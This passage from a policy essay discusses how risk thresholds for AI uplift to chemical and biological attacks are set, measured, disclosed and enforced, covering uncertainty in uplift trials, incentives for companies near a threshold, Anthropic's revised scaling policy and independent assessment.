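The margin works less well for the hardest stages of an attack. Suppose again that an attacker's chances of success are 0.5 for information, 0.1 for materials and 0.1 for handling. An AI model that raises the first chance to 0.75 crosses the threshold, although the overall chance of success rises only by half. A model that raises the last chance to 0.3 stays below the threshold but triples the overall chance. Righetti's laboratory trigger, which he links to a roughly sevenfold rise in risk, requires a rise of only ten percentage points. A margin that is cautious for written plans can therefore be too wide for laboratory work. Evaluators would also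 need a rule based on ratios for stages where success is now rare.

Raman and colleagues also describe two ways to account for statistical uncertainty. An evaluator can require the average uplift to be below the threshold or, more strictly, the top of the confidence interval. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger study. Until that study is complete, an evaluator using the stricter test treats the uncertain result as if the threshold had been crossed, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

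### Incentives near the line

Anyone who knows where a threshold is can stay just below it, as Syria may have done with its small attacks. A company can also avoid finding out whether it has crossed one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one of Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because declaring it could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

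Counting a threshold as crossed unless testing can rule it out reverses part of this incentive. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of ten percentage points, and a model really raises novices' success from 10% to 15%. If a trial with 40 people in each group found exactly those rates, the 95% interval for the uplift would extend to almost 20 points, so the model would count as having crossed. With 400 people in each group, the interval would end just below ten points, and the model would not count as having crossed. This rule therefore gives a company a reason to pay for the larger trial, whereas a company that had to act only on proof of danger would do best with a small trial or none.

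But large trials are expensive. At the Active Site trial's cost per participant, a trial of 800 people would cost about $10 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but a university laboratory releasing a biological design tool probably couldn't.

The rule also does little about a company that interprets its own results. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. The same argument applies to confirming that a model has crossed a threshold.

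### Gradual crossings

There may be no recognisable moment when models cross a threshold. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a 2026 online essay, argues that people who proposed red lines imagined that a capability would appear, everyone would notice and something would change. In practice, according to the essay, the capability arrives, companies deploy it and people argue about definitions afterwards. No clean public measurement shows when AI began to give novices real help with biology. The essay concludes too quickly that AI has already crossed most plausible lines, since it concedes that the evidence on biological weapons is unclear. But its description fits the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons well.

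Regular review dates help with this problem because someone then has to decide whether models have crossed the threshold, even if no single event has prompted a review. At a workshop with 22 experts, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.), participants could not agree on how often to update risk models. They generally did not want to rely on the calendar alone, and wanted to update when important new evidence appeared, such as a much more capable model or the failure of a central assumption.

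Scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by new evidence both seem necessary. An important model can appear the day after a scheduled review, but reviewers who wait for important evidence may never act on a series of small advances. Anterola and colleagues suggest watching for a persistent rise in estimates of attackers' success at the later, mostly physical stages.

### Lines that nobody enforces

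The essay's writer also argued, in the discussion below it, that every red line people draw and then ignore weakens the next one, so an AI-enabled chemical attack that killed dozens might seem like just another crossed line. Karl von Wendt, who had written about red lines several years earlier, replied that past failures are a reason to agree on better lines, just as a murder is no argument against criminal law. The comparison makes red lines look stronger than they are, because police and courts enforce criminal law. Both writers agreed that red lines need enforcement.

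Von Wendt defines a red line as something people must not do, such as releasing an unsafe model, rather than an event that must not happen. A regulator can hold a particular company to a rule about releases, but if the red line is "an AI-assisted attack", there may be nobody to hold to it until the attack has happened.

Companies also lose credibility when they withdraw a commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated Anthropic's revision as a matter of trust, because the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could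 easily have thought the company was binding itself.

His 2024 primer had suggested stating such escape clauses openly. A company that uses a prominent escape clause probably loses less trust than one that surprises people, but the clause also weakens the promise. In a close race, a less careful rival will often be near enough to justify using it.

Companies and governments should promise only what they are prepared to do. Technical feasibility is seldom the main obstacle. In the survey that Raman and colleagues cite, almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or deployment immediately after a breach. Political and legal support for a threatened response can be much harder to obtain, as it was in the case of Syria.

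### Waiting for harm

A confirmed attack would be the most persuasive trigger, but it would come too late to prevent that attack. Governments can also use earlier signs as triggers, and require stronger evidence for more expensive measures. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion in damage, and either of two measures would halve its probability. A measure that costs $10 million is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.2%, while one that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. An early, ambiguous sign could justify the $10 million measure, but the $1 billion measure would need much stronger evidence.

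Early signs also produce more false alarms, so the first response should be a step officials can easily repeat, such as preserving records or commissioning a test. Even then, repeated false alarms can reduce trust, as they did with BioWatch.

Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a firm line earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences usually take longer and cost more than software patches. In his primer, Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments mainly for dangers that people can and should prevent. He thinks it might be better to notice and react to harms that build up through many small incidents. A pandemic clearly belongs in the first group, but chemical attacks are a less clear case because they would probably be smaller.

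### How much to publish

A government that publishes a threshold tells everyone what it is watching. A buyer who knew exactly what makes a DNA supplier suspicious could try to avoid it, and a developer with the test questions could train a model on them. But a secret threshold can't deter anyone, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have moved it.

Participants in the risk-modelling workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see general findings and trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and figures. A government could handle a trigger the same way. It could publish a general description of the event, who confirms it and what follows, but keep the test data and precise warning signs secret. It could also give an independent auditor a dated copy of the secret part, so the auditor could later check whether anyone had changed it.

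Secrecy should cover only information an attacker could use, and an attacker could not have used the names of the WHO's advisers in 2009. Developers may also keep quiet because a company that reports a danger before it has a remedy risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that report such dangers in good faith.

### What the risk-modelling workshop left unsolved

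The idea of an intolerable AI risk draws on the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban weapons outright instead of managing them. A treaty can name the weapon it bans, but AI models have many uses, so a threshold has to specify how much danger is too much. Jackson and colleagues find the wording of AI companies' current thresholds too imprecise to enforce consistently.

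The danger is hard to calculate, partly because risk models include only the scenarios somebody thought of. Workshop participants warned that many estimates may therefore be minimums. A government can still use a minimum to compare two safeguards, but not to show that an AI model is safe. If three known routes to an attack add up to half the permitted risk, a fourth route that nobody modelled could push the total over the limit.

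Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that helps with one stage of an attack is likely to help with others. Suppose a future AI model is equally likely to be strong, giving an attacker a 0.9 chance of success at each of two stages, or weak, giving a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the two averages gives an overall chance of 0.25. But the attacker's overall chance is 0.81 if the AI model is strong and 0.01 if it is weak, so the correct figure is the average of those, 0.41. Accounting for correlations between inputs quickly becomes laborious, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

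Nobody can fully check these risk estimates unless the catastrophe happens. Researchers can check parts of them, for example by using a risk model to predict the result of a laboratory trial before adding the trial's data to the model. They can also compare several models that rest on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the risk but produce the same ranking of safeguards, a government can still choose between safeguards, though it would have much more trouble defending a precise risk threshold.

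Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds registered in advance to need simpler, more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does. A threshold that is easy to enforce will therefore leave out some of what experts know. The workshop did not settle who should maintain the risk models, although its report warns against letting an organisation audit developers it also provides services to.

### Judging each case without a fixed line

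Anthropic decided to rely less on fixed thresholds because pre-set capability levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but its own uncertainty about the risk weakened that case.

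Five of the 25 researchers interviewed about automated AI research also preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds. One of them thought fixed thresholds would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. In practice, thresholds and judgment overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies' frameworks often require an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards, which involves judgment.

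Case-by-case assessment demands much more of the assessor than a fixed test does. The assessor has to understand both biology and how attackers might use AI, a combination that workshop participants considered rare. They also need access to unpublished test results, records of misuse and details of the safeguards, and enough staff to keep up with new models. And they must be willing to tell a company to stop without a rule to cite. One interviewed researcher considered red lines the crudest possible form of supervision but the most trustworthy.

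Companies still have a conflict of interest without a fixed threshold, because a company that finds a serious risk has to act on it at its own expense. Anthropic's new policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with few or no redactions, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models did not yet require such a review.

A fixed threshold can also trigger an assessment without determining its result. Once a model crosses the threshold, an independent assessor would have to reach a decision by a set date and publish the reasons. The rule should specify what happens if the assessor can't decide. For a closed model, the default could be temporary safeguards that the developer may later relax. For an open-weight model, the default should be to delay the release, since the developer can still publish the model later.
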